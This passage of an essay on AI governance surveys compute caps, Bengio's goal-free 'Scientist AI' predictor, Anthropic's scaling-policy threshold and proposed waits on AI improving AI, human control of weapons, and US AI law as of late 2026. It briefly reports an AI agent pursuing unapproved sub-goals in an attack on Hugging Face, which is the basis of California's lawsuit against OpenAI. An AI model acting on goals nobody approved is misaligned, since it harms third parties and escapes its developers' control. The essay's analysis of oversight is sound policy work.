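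His other main tool is a hard cap on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. Only a few companies make the necessary chips, and they could build in ways to enforce the cap. For example, a chip might need a licence that a regulator renews every few days. Its response time could also show roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away.

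Aguirre acknowledges that a cap would become outdated. He cites a finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If other AI followed the same trend, regulators would have to lower the cap tenfold about every two and a half years to keep the same ability out of reach, and the cap would eventually cover ordinary computers. The United States and China would also each have to decide against building superintelligence, and then find a way to verify that the other was complying.

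In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead, Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He answers that humanity can wait and enjoy the benefits later. That is true of humanity as a whole, but people who are ill now would bear much of the harm from the delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in an essay that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure.

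### Independent decision-making: a predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals, which explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part proposes theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues expect the system to help scientists, check the actions that other agents propose and support research on safer AI.

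Developers first train today's language models to continue human text, then to produce answers that people like. Bengio thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out an alternative.

1. Software rewrites most sources as records of who claimed what. A company's statement that its product is safe becomes evidence that the company said so, and the predictor has to judge separately whether it is true.
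2. Training rewards the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data. It never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so steering events brings no advantage.
3. Before releasing an answer or taking an action, the surrounding software asks the predictor how likely harm is, and holds back if the risk is too high.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

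chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define *R*, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well each fits the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training doesn't reward such errors. They don't measure either one, and they haven't supplied a complete algorithm for step 1 yet.

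Anyone could still turn the predictor into an agent by adding a scaffold that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal and carries it out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and their proof covers neither misuse nor the safety of such scaffolds. They recommend putting any agency a system needs into a scaffold, where people can inspect the code and the predictor can block harmful actions.

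Scientist AI therefore doesn't withhold autonomy. If it works, it prevents the model from having final goals of its own, and the agent's goals are the ones people write into the scaffold. Such an agent could still have great influence, but it would mostly use that influence as its principal wishes. Someone with bad intentions could write in a harmful goal and remove the veto.

Governments are paying for some of the research. In September, LawZero (2026), Bengio's organisation, announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. A company can ignore this approach if it finds ordinary training cheaper, but it would give up less by using the predictor to check its existing agents than by replacing them with it.

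### Self-updating: company thresholds

AI companies have set thresholds for the point at which AI speeds up AI research enough to require more precautions. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a company can meet the policy's threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to see or expect dramatically faster progress, with three requirements:

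- Progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much.
- AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

On 2 November 2026, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it, based on METR's assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that outsiders can't check the decision because the forecasts behind it are not public.

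Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Its plans include recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", which is a direct statement of premise 4. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July.

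### Self-updating: speed limits

Even so, Anthropic has accepted some delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he wants a law that includes speed limits on AI improving AI. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait itself and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

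A wait matters more when new models arrive more often. If one arrives every 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, and probably by less, since the previous model can keep working during the wait. If one arrives every 30 days, the same wait could lengthen the cycle by 47%, and a 90-day wait could make it four times as long. A fixed wait would therefore do little now, but it would stop the cycle from shrinking to a few days. It wouldn't limit how much each model improves on the last.

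For now, the cost to Anthropic looks small. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. A longer wait would cost more and could let a rival that didn't wait catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but praising it required nothing of them. Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition is pushing companies toward recklessness, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning.

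Willison (2026) quotes a proposal from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but says that anyone who does should accept this rule, because the frontier would then stop advancing. However, the second-best company could use the best model to overtake the leader, which would still advance the frontier. The rule would spread power more evenly, but it might not slow AI down.

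If all the leading companies agreed to limits and could verify compliance, none would gain an advantage by ignoring them. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic suggested treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a data centre is serving customers or improving the next model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated how hard self-improving AI would be to control.

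### Embodiment: human control of force

Few people propose keeping AI out of machines altogether, since that would mean giving up driverless cars and most new robots. The main dispute is over weapons. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

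A rule requiring a person to be involved in the decision to fire would restrict an AI agent's authority but not its embodiment, since the AI could still fly a drone. The word "involved" is weak because it could cover an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues show why a real check matters with a case from 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. War preparations began before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. Such a check takes time, which an army may be unwilling to lose if it thinks the enemy's weapons fire without human approval. A rival could also secretly break a rule requiring that approval, because a drone that waits for it looks the same as one that doesn't.

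On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree on a broader principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Woollacott 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). He was mainly worried about AI that builds itself. Neither his appeal nor the statements from Shenzhen are binding.

### The law in December 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main state laws.

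| Measure | Status | Distinctive provisions | Condition it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | No binding federal safety standards | None directly |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Self-updating and independent decision-making |
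| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |

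The state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, which costs them little. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. State laws against AI personhood don't limit any of the four conditions either.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If progress continued at twice its earlier pace, AI would advance as much in those 18 months as it previously did in three years.

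A lawsuit could have an effect sooner. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the court agrees, developers will have a strong financial reason to prevent agents from pursuing sub-goals that nobody approved, even during tests. Aguirre wants liability to have a similar effect, although California must show that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, which strict liability would not require. A ruling against OpenAI would put pressure on every developer that does business in California, including its main American rivals. It would do much less to restrain a developer abroad with no American business, or someone running a downloaded model in secret.
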